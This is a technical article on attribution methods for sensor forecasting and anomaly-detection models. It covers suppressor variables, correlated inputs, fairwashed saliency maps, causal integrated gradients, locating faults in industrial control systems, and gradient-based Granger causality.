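Retraining a model without a sensor can make its forecasts worse even if that sensor's readings are unrelated to the target. This happens when the sensor measures interference that also affects a second sensor, and the model uses the first sensor to remove that interference from the second sensor's readings. Attribution maps mark such a sensor as important, and researchers disagree about whether they should. A related problem is that if two sensors' readings always move together, the data can't show how a model should respond when they diverge.

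### A sensor that measures only interference

Suppose accelerometer A, on a bearing, picks up the bearing's own vibration s plus floor vibration n from nearby machines. Accelerometer B, on the floor, picks up only n:

A = s + n

B = n

The estimate A − B recovers s exactly. Its gradient is 1 for A and −1 for B, so a saliency map of absolute values makes the two sensors equally bright. But if the floor and the bearing vibrate independently, B alone is useless for estimating s. If s has variance 1 and n has variance 4, the best linear estimate from A alone explains 20% of the variance in s, while A and B together explain all of it. Statisticians call B a suppressor, an input unrelated to the target that helps a model cancel noise in another input.

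*cc-Shapley* (2026) treats suppression as a case of collider bias. A collider is a variable with two causes. Here the collider is A, and its causes are s and n. Among records where A reads 7, a higher reading from B means that less of the 7 came from the bearing. B is therefore closely related to s among records with the same value of A, even though it is unrelated to s over all records.

A suppressor can even get the largest weight in a model. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) analyses a classifier with two inputs. The first is the class, coded as −1 or 1, plus noise. The second is only noise, correlated with the noise in the first. If the two noises have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c, the best linear classifier gives the second input a weight −c × s₁/s₂ times that of the first. With c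 = 0.8, s₁ = 3 and s₂ = 1, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times as large in magnitude as that of the only informative input. If the inputs are standardised, the informative input has the larger weight, but the suppressor's is still about three quarters as large.

They then derived the scores that common methods give in this example. Gradients, integrated gradients, LIME, permutation importance (which shuffles one input and measures the loss of accuracy) and the usual Shapley values all credit the suppressor. (The paper's formula for integrated gradients contains squared readings, which is wrong for a linear model, but the correct score also credits the suppressor unless it equals its baseline.)

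A few methods gave the suppressor a score of exactly zero because they use the statistics of the data as well as the model. The simplest, called Pattern, scores each input by its covariance with the model's output. In the bearing example the output is s, so Pattern gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 0.

In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) argue from these results that a method should give an input a nonzero score only if the input is statistically associated with the target, a condition they call the statistical association property. One of their examples is a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Blood pressure tends to change with age, so a good model may use age to subtract the part of the blood pressure that is normal for the patient's age. A doctor who sees age on the attribution map could easily mistake it for a risk factor,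 or might distrust the model because they know it isn't one.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) tested the same idea on 8 × 8 images. The class affected pixels in the upper left and lower left corners, and a distractor unrelated to the class affected the upper left and upper right. Most methods highlighted the upper right corner, which contained no information about the class. Permutation importance and layer-wise relevance propagation scored it well above the lower left corner, which contained the class signal without the distractor.

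Pattern and its neural-network version, PatternNet, were best at finding the correct corners. However, PatternNet's maps of single images closely matched its average map and barely resembled the images. Such maps are useful for learning about the training data, but not for finding out why an alarm went off at 14:00.

### Should B be on the map?

One reason to keep B on the map is that the model's output depends on it. If the bearing vibration is 2 and the floor vibration is 5, A reads 7, B reads 5 and the estimate is 2. If B fails and reads zero, the estimate jumps to 7 and may set off a false alarm. A maintenance team would therefore be wrong to remove B from its list of critical sensors just because B is unrelated to the bearing.

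Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that removing a suppressor lowers accuracy, but they see this as a flaw in removal tests because it makes methods that credit suppressors appear faithful. The objection is fair if the test is meant to find inputs associated with the target, but the test correctly shows what happens when B fails. Haufe and colleagues also accept that a developer may want a list of every input the model uses, and that no single explanation can serve every user. The two sides therefore disagree more about what people will take "important" to mean than about the facts.

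A more serious weakness of the association requirement is that two inputs can be informative together when neither is informative alone. Suppose a valve is told to open half the time and to close half the time, and a fault, equally likely under either command, makes it do the opposite. Neither the command nor the valve's position alone gives any information about whether there is a fault, but comparing the two identifies every fault. A method with the statistical association property would have to give both inputs zero, even when the model uses them to detect every fault correctly. *cc-Shapley* makes the same general criticism, and Wilming, Budding and colleagues leave such cases to future work.

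### Two models that agree on all real data

With a suppressor, the data at least determine the model's weights. If two readings are always proportional, they don't. A preprint from July 2026, *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations*, shows this with three forecasters that take in two successive readings, x₁ and x₂, from one sensor:

f₁ = βx₂

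f₂ = βx₂ + γx₁

f₃ = βx₂ + γ(x₂ − δx₁)

If the second reading is always exactly δ times the first, the bracket in f₃ is zero in every record, so f₁ and f₃ give identical forecasts on all real data, including any test set. Yet the gradient with respect to x₁ is 0 for f₁ and −γδ for f₃. The preprint compares f₁ with f₂ on slightly different data, where x₂ is δx₁ plus random noise.

The table shows the average size of the score for x₁.

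| Method | f₁ | f₂ | f₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Score the preprint considers correct | zero | above zero | zero |

The saliency scores match the formulas for γ = 0.5 and δ = 0.5. The integrated gradients scores are 0.8 times as large, which fits a standard normal x₁ and a baseline of zero, since the average distance of x₁ from zero is then 0.8.

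Under f₁, the first reading is related to the forecast only because it influences the second, and both gradient methods correctly give it zero. For gradients, this contradicts the claim in the preprint's abstract that existing methods conflate direct dependence with mediated dependence, in which one reading matters only through another. The gradient methods fail only under f₃, where their scores depend on how the model would respond to pairs of readings that never occur.

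The preprint proposes a standard called DAG-faithfulness. A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a diagram of arrows that never form a loop. Here an arrow runs from a reading to a forecast if the reading still gives information about the forecast when all the other readings are known. An explanation is DAG-faithful if the graph it implies has the same conditional independencies as the graph of the model. The preprint reduces this to two conditions:

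- Two models that agree on all realistic data must get the same scores.
- A reading must get zero if it adds no information about the model's output once all the other readings are known.

The second condition fails on the preprint's own example. If x₂ is exactly δx₁, each reading can be calculated from the other, so neither adds information once the other is known. Both must therefore score zero, even though the forecast depends only on them. The first condition has a related problem. A fourth model, f₄ = βδx₁, also agrees with f₁ on all real data. Any method that meets the condition must give f₁ and f₄ the same scores, so it can't show that f₁ uses only the second reading and f₄ only the first.

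Methods that replace readings with more realistic values avoided the false credit under f₃, but they gave little or no credit to x₁ under f₂, which uses it directly. FIT and WinIT gave x₁ zero under all three models, and Dynamask gave it 0.01 under f₂.

Real sensors are never exactly proportional, but nearly proportional readings cause much the same problem. Suppose x₂ differs from δx₁ by noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the target has unpredictable noise with a standard deviation of 1. Even with 10,000 records, a regression estimates γ with a standard error of about 1 / (0.01 × √10,000) = 1. An error of that size changes a typical forecast by 0.01, which is negligible next to the target's noise, but it changes the gradient with respect to x₂ by 1.

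### Changing the map without changing the outputs

*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020) showed that someone could exploit this freedom deliberately. In its example, a bank scores loan applicants with a weight of 0.9 on gender and 0.1 on income. The bank then adds taxes paid as an input, where tax is always 40% of income, and adds 1,000 × (0.4 × income − taxes) to the score. This term is zero for every real applicant, so nobody's result changes. But the gradient is now 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes, which makes the 0.9 for gender look negligible.

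They also proved a general version. If data with D inputs vary in only d independent directions, someone can build a model that gives the same outputs on all the data but has almost any gradient map. With scores scaled to lie between −0.5 and 0.5, the mean squared difference from the chosen map is at most d/D. For a window of 10,000 readings that vary in 100 independent directions, this limit is 0.01. Training without intent to mislead is unlikely to produce a map this misleading. But because someone could build such a model deliberately, a supplier's saliency map and good test results are not enough to show that an alarm ignores a particular sensor.

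As a remedy, Anders and colleagues propose keeping only the part of the gradient that points along directions in which the data vary. With β = 1, γ = 0.5 and δ = 0.5, the gradients are (0, 1) for f₁ and (−0.25, 1.5) for f₃. In the data, x₂ rises by 0.5 whenever x₁ rises by 1, and projecting either gradient onto that direction gives (0.4, 0.2). The two models now have the same map, as the first condition for DAG-faithfulness requires. But the map gives x₁ twice the score of x₂, even though f₁ never uses x₁.

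### Explaining the model or explaining the data

Janzing and colleagues hold that an attribution should explain how the function responds to any input, including unrealistic ones. They apply this to Shapley values, which require a way to fill in the inputs that aren't yet known. Marginal averaging draws them from the whole dataset, regardless of the known inputs. Conditional averaging draws them only from records that match the known inputs, which avoids impossible combinations. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that the two methods agree only when the inputs are independent.

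One argument against conditional averaging is that it credits inputs the model doesn't use. Suppose a model outputs x₁ and ignores x₂, but the two inputs are always equal, both 0 half the time and both 1 the other half. When both are 1, the output is 0.5 above its average. Conditional averaging gives each input 0.25, while marginal averaging gives x₁ the full 0.5 and x₂ nothing.

Conditional averaging doesn't reduce a suppressor's score to zero either. In the bearing example, suppose both vibrations are normally distributed with mean zero, and that A reads 7 and B reads 5. The expected output is 1.4 if only A is known, 0 if only B is known and 2 if both are known. Averaging over the two orders gives A a score of 1.7 and B a score of 0.3. These scores are closer to what most people would expect than the 7 and −5 that marginal averaging gives.

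Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice depends on the use, and they tested one use of each kind. In the first, they trained a model to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by one score or the other, and set the features to their averages in that order. Predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This was almost guaranteed, because for a linear model the marginal score is exactly the change in output when one feature is set to its average.

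The second, more informative test used real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. The model was a lasso, a regression that tends to pick one input from a correlated group and drop the others. Conditional scores recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal scores did, because they gave credit to correlated genes that the lasso had dropped. But marginal scores did about as well with a regression that spread its weights over correlated genes. That regression took seconds to fit, while the conditional scores took six hours to prepare. A scientist can therefore often get the benefit of conditional scores by choosing a different model.

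The approach of Janzing and colleagues is right for a failed sensor. A sensor that sticks at zero while its neighbours' readings keep changing produces the kind of unrealistic input that conditional averaging avoids. The best evidence comes from running the model with the faulty value inserted.

A tampered sensor calls for the same approach, but the risk is greater because an attacker can look for the most damaging input. Someone who can alter x₁ but not x₂ cannot change f₁, but can move f₃ by 0.25 per unit change in x₁. If γ were 50 instead of 0.5, f₃ would move by 25 per unit, and tests on past data would still show no difference between the models. A map restricted to realistic inputs would not show this weakness. A separate alarm on x₂ − δx₁ would catch the tampering.

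A scientific claim has to rest on patterns in the data that any accurate model would need to reproduce, not on the model's response to impossible inputs. The zero for x₁ under f₁ therefore isn't evidence that the first reading is unrelated to the target, and the negative gradient under f₃ isn't evidence that raising that reading would lower the target. Even then, neither conditional nor marginal scores show whether x₁ acts on the target directly, through x₂ or not at all. People often call marginal scores "interventional", but *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) points out that the name refers only to the inputs of the prediction algorithm.

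### Three checks for correlated sensors

The first check is to refit the model with each sensor alone and with both together. The table gives the share of the target's variation that a suitable model can explain in three of the examples above.

| Pair of sensors | First alone | Second alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bearing and floor accelerometers | 20% | 0% | 100% |
| Valve command and valve position | 0% | 0% | 100% |
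| Two exactly proportional readings, target βx₂ | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A sensor that explains nothing alone but improves a model that has the other sensor is either a suppressor or part of an interaction. The engineer can usually tell which from how much the other sensor explains alone. Results will be less clear on real data, so the engineer should use held-out records and repeat the fits to see how much they vary. Wilming, Budding and colleagues suggest a related shortcut of keeping only inputs that are both bright on the attribution map and associated with the target. That suits a search for symptoms of bearing wear, but it would drop the floor sensor from a list of parts that must not fail.

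The second check is to compare several equally accurate models. With β = 1 and δ = 0.5, any linear model of the two proportional readings gives the same forecasts if the weight on x₁ plus half the weight on x₂ equals 0.5. A lasso with a very small penalty gives the weights (0.5, 0), and a ridge regression, which penalises squared weights, gives (0.4, 0.2). The original f₁ has (0, 1). An engineer who had only one of these models could write a confident but arbitrary account of which reading matters. Higgs and colleagues similarly warn that when attributions are used to select predictors, the reduced model can keep its skill without reflecting the right mechanism, especially if the predictors kept are correlated with those dropped.

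For neural networks, this means training perhaps ten models with different random seeds, penalties and subsets of the data, and discarding any with clearly worse errors. If a sensor's gradient changes sign among the rest, the data don't determine its role. Agreement is weaker evidence, because models with the same design and training method may share the same arbitrary preference. Agreement also doesn't rule out a suppressor; for example, every accurate linear model of the bearing must give the floor sensor a weight close to −1.

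The third check is to change correlated sensors together, by amounts that occur in real records. One way to choose the amounts is to regress the other sensors on the one of interest. In the bearing example, A rises by 1 on average when B rises by 1, so raising both by 1 changes the output by 1 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = 0. For a linear model, this joint effect equals the Pattern score divided by the sensor's variance, so it should be zero for any suppressor uncorrelated with the model's output. For the proportional readings, raising x₁ by 1 and x₂ by 0.5 raises both f₁ and f₃ by 0.5, whereas raising only x₁ by 1 leaves f₁ unchanged and lowers f₃ by 0.25.

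A regression slope can combine the effects of several physical causes. When A rises by 1, B rises by 0.8 on average, because the data mix bearing vibration, which moves only A, with floor vibration, which moves both equally. If the engineer knows how the sensors pick up each source, it's better to test the sources separately. One more unit of bearing vibration raises the estimate by 1, one more unit of floor vibration leaves it unchanged, and an error of +1 in the floor sensor alone lowers it by 1.

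## Direct effects, total effects and the source of a fault

Two sensors are often correlated because the quantity at one drives the quantity at the other. In a heating system, let x₁ be a boiler's heat output, x₂ the temperature of the water leaving it, and y the temperature of a room, each recorded as a departure from its usual value:

x₂(t) = 0.8x₁(t − 1) + noise

y(t) = 0.5x₂(t − 1) + noise

If the boiler's output is one unit higher at time t − 1, the water is 0.8 warmer at time t and the room is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 warmer at time t + 1. This 0.4 is the boiler's total effect on the room, which includes the response of the water. The direct effect, with the water temperature held fixed, is zero because the boiler warms the room only through the water.

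A correct forecaster that has both sensors' readings up to time t predicts y(t + 1) as 0.5x₂(t). Its gradient with respect to x₁(t − 1) is zero, which is the direct effect. If someone removes the water sensor and refits the model, the best forecast becomes 0.4x₁(t − 1) and the gradient becomes 0.4, which is the total effect. The boiler's influence on the room is the same in both cases, but the refitted model is less accurate. If both noise terms have variance 1, its error variance is 1.25 instead of 1.

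Whether an effect counts as direct therefore depends on which other sensors the model has. Adding a sensor on the radiator, for example, could reduce the water's gradient to zero too. The dependency graph in *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* has arrows only from readings to forecasts. It would describe this forecaster correctly but show no influence of the boiler on the room.

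Direct and total effects can also have opposite signs. Suppose the boiler's fan draws cold air into the room, which adds −0.1x₁(t − 1) to y(t + 1). The gradient for the boiler is then −0.1, but raising its output still warms the room, by 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3.

### Differentiating through a multi-step forecast

An engineer can get the total effect without discarding the water sensor if the model forecasts every sensor one step ahead:

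1. Start from the readings at time t − 1 and forecast the water temperature, x₂(t) = 0.8x₁(t − 1).
2. Feed that forecast back in as if it were a measurement, and forecast y(t + 1) as half of it.
3. Differentiate the final forecast with respect to x₁(t − 1) through both runs. The chain rule gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

If the forecast instead starts at time t, the model receives the measured x₂(t), which stays fixed when x₁(t − 1) changes, so the gradient is zero again.

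In a larger network, multiplying two tables of one-step slopes gives the slopes two steps ahead, as in the adjoint of a weather model. Each entry in the result is a sum over every route through an intermediate sensor, and each route contributes the product of its two slopes.

A gradient computed through fed-back forecasts includes indirect effects only if the model forecasts every quantity that carries them, including valve positions and other settings that a controller changes in response. The software must also track how each fed-back forecast depends on the readings that produced it. Some training code deliberately stops tracking this to save memory, and the gradient then omits the indirect effects without warning.

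The one-step slopes also have to be right, because their errors multiply. If both slopes in the heating system are 20% too high, the total effect comes out as 0.58 instead of 0.4. Over ten links with the same error, the total effect would be about six times its true value. The Lorenz experiment showed that a low forecast error doesn't guarantee accurate slopes. Even a long history of good forecasts doesn't make a slope causal if a hidden common cause drives both sensors.

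In nonlinear systems, feeding back an average prediction can also give the wrong gradient because it ignores noise. Suppose y(t + 1) is the cube of the water temperature x₂(t), and the noise in x₂ has a standard deviation of 1. At x₁ = 0 the model feeds back an average water temperature of 0, where the cube is flat, so the gradient is zero. But the real water temperature varies around 0, and the average effect of x₁ on y is 2.4 per unit. Feeding back many random draws of x₂ and averaging their gradients gives the correct effect.

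### Causal integrated gradients

*Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail et al., 2026) keeps the original model and adds a causal graph of its inputs. Ordinary integrated gradients assigns the boiler zero attribution because the slope with respect to x₁ is zero along the whole path from the baseline. The new method uses the same straight path but splits each input's change along it into a part that the input's causes explain and a part that they don't.

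The user supplies a graph without loops, in which an arrow from one input to another means that the first is a direct cause (a parent) of the second (its child). The method then trains a model sⱼ to predict each input j from its parents. The score of input i is the sum of two terms:

direct term = average over the path of ∂F/∂xᵢ × (change in xᵢ that its parents don't explain)

indirect term = sum over children j of the average of ∂F/∂xⱼ × ∂sⱼ/∂xᵢ × (whole change in xᵢ)

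Here F is the forecaster, and each change is the total movement from baseline to input. (On a curved relation, the method adds up small steps instead.)

Suppose the boiler reads 2 and the water 2.1, with a baseline of zero for both. The forecast is 0.5 × 2.1 = 1.05, and ordinary integrated gradients attributes all of it to the water. The boiler accounts for 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 of the water's 2.1, leaving 0.5 unexplained. Causal integrated gradients therefore gives the boiler 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8 and the water 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which still add up to 1.05.

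The indirect term covers only one link. If a fuel valve drives the boiler, the valve gets an attribution of zero, because its only child is the boiler and the forecaster doesn't use the boiler's reading. Changes that began at the valve are attributed to the boiler instead. Michiels and colleagues add a term for routes of two links, which attributes those changes to the valve. They also derive a formula for routes of any length, but their software handles only routes of up to two links. That could be a serious limit for sensor data. If a disturbance passes through ten links, each with a one-minute delay, the method needs ten-link routes to trace it back to its source.

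The method also violates the dummy axiom, which requires a score of zero for any input the model doesn't use. The boiler scores 0.8 even though a wrong boiler reading would leave this forecast unchanged. Michiels and colleagues intended this and say the method isn't meant for debugging a model.

The water's score is also much smaller than its effect. Resetting the water temperature to zero would lower the forecast by 1.05, but the water scores only 0.25 because the method has already credited the rest to the boiler. The scores are useful for finding where a change began, but they are a poor guide to which intermediate quantity an operator could adjust. Michiels and colleagues partly acknowledge this weakness when they say the method may underweight intermediate inputs.

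### How well do the scores match interventions?

Michiels and colleagues built random causal systems with 100 to 1,000 inputs, using five systems of each size. They fitted a lasso regression to a target that depended on 20% of the inputs. They calculated how setting one input to its recorded value instead of its baseline would change the regression's output, with the inputs downstream responding to the change. They ranked the inputs by this effect and by each attribution method for 100 samples per system.

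For inputs with no parents, causal integrated gradients reportedly had a near-perfect rank correlation. Causal Shapley values, which use the same graph, scored slightly lower, and ordinary integrated gradients scored much lower. Causal integrated gradients also had the highest correlation when the comparison included every input. It ran in minutes, while the Shapley-based methods took hours.

Ordinary integrated gradients doesn't use the graph and the methods compared with it do, so the comparison partly measures the benefit of having the graph. The main test also used the exact equations linking the inputs, although a version that learned these relations from data, given only the graph, did almost as well. Causal Shapley values may have been less accurate because Michiels and colleagues sampled only ten random orders of the inputs, and four in the larger systems. The graphs had a maximum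 depth of 2, so the test provides little evidence about long chains.

Two further tests used gene activity, where proteins called transcription factors switch other genes on and off. In the simulated one, a network estimated how far each cell had developed, and the known drivers were a small set of transcription factors among more than 2,300 genes. On a scale where a random ranking scores 0 and a perfect one 100, causal integrated gradients scored 97.8. Michiels and colleagues then damaged the part of the graph that contained the drivers:

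| Change to the graph | 25% of links | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links removed | 93.3 | 89.5 | 70.4 |
| Links reversed | 78.6 | 61.8 | 50.7 |
| False links added | 96.4 | 95.4 | 93.9 |

Reversing a quarter of the links did more harm than removing half. An engineer who is unsure which of two sensors drives the other may therefore do better leaving out the link than guessing its direction.

The last test used real blood cells, some of them exposed to interferon-β, an immune signal. Causal integrated gradients was better at finding the transcription factors that responded, with an enrichment score two to three times those of the other methods. But of the ten genes whose scores differed most between exposed and unexposed cells, only 34% to 52% had clearly changed in activity themselves, compared with 94% to 100% for ordinary integrated gradients. The causal method favoured the genes that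 control those that reacted. Part of its advantage in finding transcription factors may be built in, because the list of responsive factors came from an inferred network that also places transcription factors upstream.

None of these tests used time series. For a sensor network, someone would first have to supply the graph, with a separate node for each sensor at each time step. This removes loops, such as a pump raising a tank's level and the level switching off the pump, because each link runs from an earlier reading to a later one.

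### When the highest score marks a symptom

A technician who mistakes a fault's effects for its cause can end up searching in the wrong place. *From Graphs to Gradients* (2026) describes an attack on SWaT, a scaled-down water treatment plant built for security research, in which the attacker froze the first tank's level sensor at a low value. A controller that receives a low reading will normally keep filling the tank, so pumps and flows elsewhere can look abnormal while the frozen reading looks ordinary.

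The heating system can show the same problem. Suppose the boiler's sensor sticks at 0 while its real output is 5 above normal. Allowing for the delays, the water reads 4 and the room reads 2, as they should. An alarm model scores how badly the readings fit together:

score = (x₂ − 0.8x₁)² + (y − 0.5x₂)²

The score is 16 and comes entirely from the mismatch between the boiler and the water. The table shows how three methods attribute it.

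| Method | Boiler (stuck) | Water | Room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients from the nearest normal state | 7.1 | 8.9 | 0 |
| Fall in score when one reading is replaced to match the others | 16 | 12.7 | −1.5 |

With a baseline of zero, the stuck boiler sensor gets no blame because it also reads zero. The nearest normal state, ignoring noise, is 2.2 for the boiler, 1.8 for the water and 0.9 for the room. With that state as the baseline, the boiler gets some blame because its reading differs from 2.2, but the healthy water sensor still ranks first. The last method replaces each reading with its value in the normal state that best matches the other two readings. It ranks the boiler first because the room temperature is consistent with the water reading. Without the room sensor, the boiler and the water would tie at 16, and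 nobody could tell from the readings which sensor was wrong.

If the boiler instead produces too much heat and all three sensors work, a one-step forecaster misses the jump at the boiler but correctly predicts the warmer water and room that follow. Its largest error is at the source, so forecast errors can locate a process fault, whereas a map of unusual readings would highlight all three sensors.

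### Nearest-normal baselines in office buildings

*Interpretable, Multidimensional, Multimodal Anomaly Detection with Negative Sampling* (Sipple, 2020) introduced the nearest-normal baseline for heating, cooling and power equipment in Google's offices. The method trains a classifier to distinguish recorded states from random combinations of values, with an output near 1 for normal states and near 0 for abnormal ones. For each alarm, it finds the closest recorded state that the classifier scores as clearly normal and applies integrated gradients with that state as the baseline. The technician sees each measurement's share of the attribution and its value in that normal state.

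Using the closest normal state as the baseline keeps the comparison within one operating mode. A thermostat that malfunctions at night, when the building saves energy, is compared with a normal night instead of a working afternoon. But each state describes a single moment, with the hour and weekday among its inputs, so the attribution map can't show which measurement changed first.

The system monitored over 15,000 devices in 145 buildings, and more than 44% of the device alarms led to a call to technical support. This is good evidence that the alarms were useful, but it doesn't show how often the blame scores identified the right part. Sipple demonstrated those scores on synthetic data.

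According to Sipple, a single abnormal measurement usually means a broken sensor, while several together point to a mechanical failure such as a stuck damper. This rule can fail when a controller acts on the broken sensor's readings. In *A general-purpose method for applying Explainable AI for Anomaly Detection*, Sipple and Youssef (2022) describe an air-supply unit whose temperature sensor failed intermittently, but the visible sign was an airflow far above its set point. They conclude that the attribution map should show symptoms and the expert should find the cause. Their method had lower attribution errors than LIME and SHAP, but the correct answers in that test were the measurements that technicians found useful for diagnosis, so a low error means that the method found the right symptoms.

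### Explaining the forecast or its error

Other alarms go off when a measurement differs from its forecast. In *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution*, Idé and Abe (2023) prove that integrated gradients, Shapley values and LIME can't explain that difference. Take the building whose predicted cooling load rises by 2 kilowatts per degree. Suppose it is 28°C outside, the forecast is 60 kilowatts and the meter reads 80. With a baseline of 25°C, integrated gradients attributes 6 kilowatts to the temperature. The attribution would still be 6 if the meter read 60 or 40, because subtracting the measured load from the forecast doesn't change the forecast's slope.

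Their alternative, likelihood compensation, computes the correction to the inputs that would make the measurement most probable under the model. In this example, an outdoor temperature about 10 degrees higher would account for the extra 20 kilowatts. This correction does depend on the size of the error, and it gives a reason to check the thermometer. But if the real cause is an open window that no sensor records, the method can only produce a correction to the inputs it has.

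The proof covers the signed difference between forecast and measurement. If the alarm score is the squared difference, the gradient is twice the error times the forecast's slope, so a larger error makes the map brighter but doesn't change how it ranks the inputs. The proof doesn't apply directly to Sipple's classifier, which takes all the measurements as inputs.

### Tests with known faults

*Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection* (Fung, Zeng and Bauer, 2024) tested eight attribution methods, including saliency maps and integrated gradients, on 156 known manipulations of sensors and actuators. Of these, 67 came from staged attacks on two real water systems and the rest from a simulated chemical plant. The detectors usually raised the alarm either immediately or long after the attack began, and the attributions computed at those moments were inaccurate. The attribution methods beat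 a simple ranking by forecast error only when the input window coincided with the start of the anomaly.

This may be because these detectors predict the next readings from earlier ones. At the first abnormal moment, the manipulated value is in the new measurement, and every reading in the input window is still normal. If the alarm comes much later, the disturbance has had time to spread. Fung and colleagues also found that small manipulations and manipulations of on/off actuators were the hardest to trace, and that combining several methods worked better than any single one.

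The replacement method in the table comes from Mishra, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection*. They replace one sensor's readings over 50 time steps with that sensor's readings from the three normal windows that best match the other sensors, then measure how far the alarm score falls. On SWaT, which has 51 sensors and actuators, they measured the share of attacked sensors and actuators that each method ranked in its top three.

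| Method | Share in the top three |
|---|---|
| Matched replacement | 54% |
| ShaTS, a version of Shapley values for time series | 39% |
| AERCA, which infers causal links from forecasts | 29% |
| KernelSHAP, standard Shapley values | 5.5% |
| Random ranking (3 of 51) | 5.9% |

Matched replacement was clearly the best of these, but it still missed nearly half of the attacked components. The share it found ranged from 43% to 56%, depending on the detector it explained. Two other causal methods, RCD and CIRCA, found none, so modelling causes doesn't guarantee that a method locates faults well. Mishra and colleagues didn't test any gradient method, so their results don't show how integrated gradients with a nearest-normal baseline would compare.

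*Enhancing Network Security Management in Water Systems using FM-based Attack Attribution* (2025) argues that the problem is scoring sensors separately, because attacks show up in how sensors and actuators interact. It uses those interactions to trace an abnormal pump back to a likely point of attack. *From Graphs to Gradients* also models dependence between components, but its links have no direction, so it relies on knowledge of the plant's control logic to infer which way the disturbance in the first tank spread.

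An engineer investigating an alarm can use these results even with an ordinary attribution method. The first step is to find when the readings first departed from their forecasts and recompute the map for a window that includes that moment. The plant's piping and control diagrams then show what lies upstream of each of the top few sensors and could have caused the change. A reading from a separate instrument can distinguish a faulty sensor from a real change in the process. In the heating example, this would mean measuring the boiler's output by hand even though its own sensor looks normal.

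## Inferring a causal graph from a forecaster's gradients

A piping diagram shows an engineer what lies upstream of an abnormal sensor, but nobody has such a diagram for a brain, a stock market or much of the climate. Several research groups try to infer a diagram from recorded series. They train a forecaster on all the series, differentiate each forecast with respect to the past readings, and draw an arrow, or edge, wherever the derivatives are large enough. A theorem from January 2026 gives conditions under which these edges match the direct causes exactly. The most demanding condition concerns quantities that nobody measured, so the recorded data can't confirm it.

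### Granger causality in terms of gradients

One series Granger-causes another if its past improves the forecast of the other beyond what all the other available series give. The classical test fits a linear forecaster with and without the candidate series and compares the errors. Suppose

y(t + 1) = 0.5y(t) + 0.3x(t) + noise

where x and the noise are unpredictable from one step to the next and both have variance 1. Leaving out x raises the error variance of the best forecast from 1 to 1.09, so x Granger-causes y. The coefficient 0.3 is also the gradient of the forecast with respect to x(t), and it would be zero if x didn't help.

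In a nonlinear forecaster the gradient changes from window to window, so it has to be averaged, and positive and negative values can cancel. If y(t + 1) is x(t)² plus noise, the gradient is 2x(t). Its average is zero when x is equally likely to be positive or negative, but the average of its square is 4 if x has variance 1. When the average square is zero, the gradient is zero in practically every window, so the forecast never depends on that reading and a forecaster without it would do as well. If the average square is above zero, the best forecast uses the reading. Checking whether the average squared gradient is above zero is therefore a nonlinear version of Granger's test.

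The answer still depends on which other series are available. In the heating system, the boiler has no edge to the room because it affects the room only through the water temperature.

### Three earlier methods

In *CAUSE*, Zhang, Panum and colleagues (2020) worked with events, such as breakdowns and maintenance visits, instead of regular readings. They trained a recurrent network to predict the expected number of events of each type until the next event of any type. They then applied integrated gradients, with a baseline that keeps the times of past events but blanks out their types. Such histories never occur in real data, so they also trained the network to predict almost no events after one. To score the influence of maintenance on breakdowns, for example, they would add up the contributions of all maintenance events to the predicted breakdowns and divide by the number of maintenance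 events. The score can be negative, as it should be if maintenance prevents breakdowns.

On simulated events that only suppress one another, their method had an AUC of 0.921. (AUC is the chance that a true link scores higher than a false one, so guessing gives 0.5.) The four other methods scored between 0.40 and 0.55, three of them because they assume that events can only encourage one another. When the simulated events did encourage one another, a method that assumes this scored 0.997, compared with 0.920 for theirs.

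Suryadi, Ong and Chew (2022), in *Jacobian Granger Causal Neural Networks for Analysis of Stationary and Nonstationary Data*, used the gradients directly. They trained a separate network for each target series and averaged its derivatives over time. They also gave each network the other sensors' readings from the same time step as the target. A tank's level at 14:01 depends on the inflow throughout the preceding minute, so the 14:00 inflow alone isn't enough to predict it. A forecaster without the 14:01 inflow has to guess it, perhaps from the pump's speed, and the pump then looks like a direct cause of the level. (The formula they give for this is wrong when the inflow is steady, but the argument holds.)

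On simulated brain scans, the method had an AUC of 0.886. The only other method that used same-time readings scored 0.865, and the remaining four scored between 0.585 and 0.668. But with same-time readings, time order no longer shows which way an influence runs. If a controller adjusts the inflow in response to the level within the same minute, the 14:01 inflow is partly an effect of the 14:01 level.

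Zhou, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Jacobian Regularizer-based Neural Granger Causality*, trained one network for all the targets and added the gradients to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = mean squared forecast error + λ × (sum of the squared derivatives)

Training then penalizes the network for depending on any reading, so it tends to keep only the dependences that noticeably improve its forecasts. On simulated brain scans, this penalty raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.266 to 0.749, where guessing gives about 0.15. With five extra layers, the gain was much smaller, from 0.227 to 0.329. On gene data with few observations, AUCs were only 0.56 to 0.68, and the other methods did no better overall.

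### The 2026 theorem

None of these papers proves when an edge is a cause. Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, do. Let y be the next value of one series, and let p(y | past) be its probability density given all the readings in the window. For each past reading x, they define

H = average over the data of [∂ log p(y | past) / ∂x]²

Their theorem says that, under the assumptions below, x is a direct cause of y exactly when H is greater than zero.

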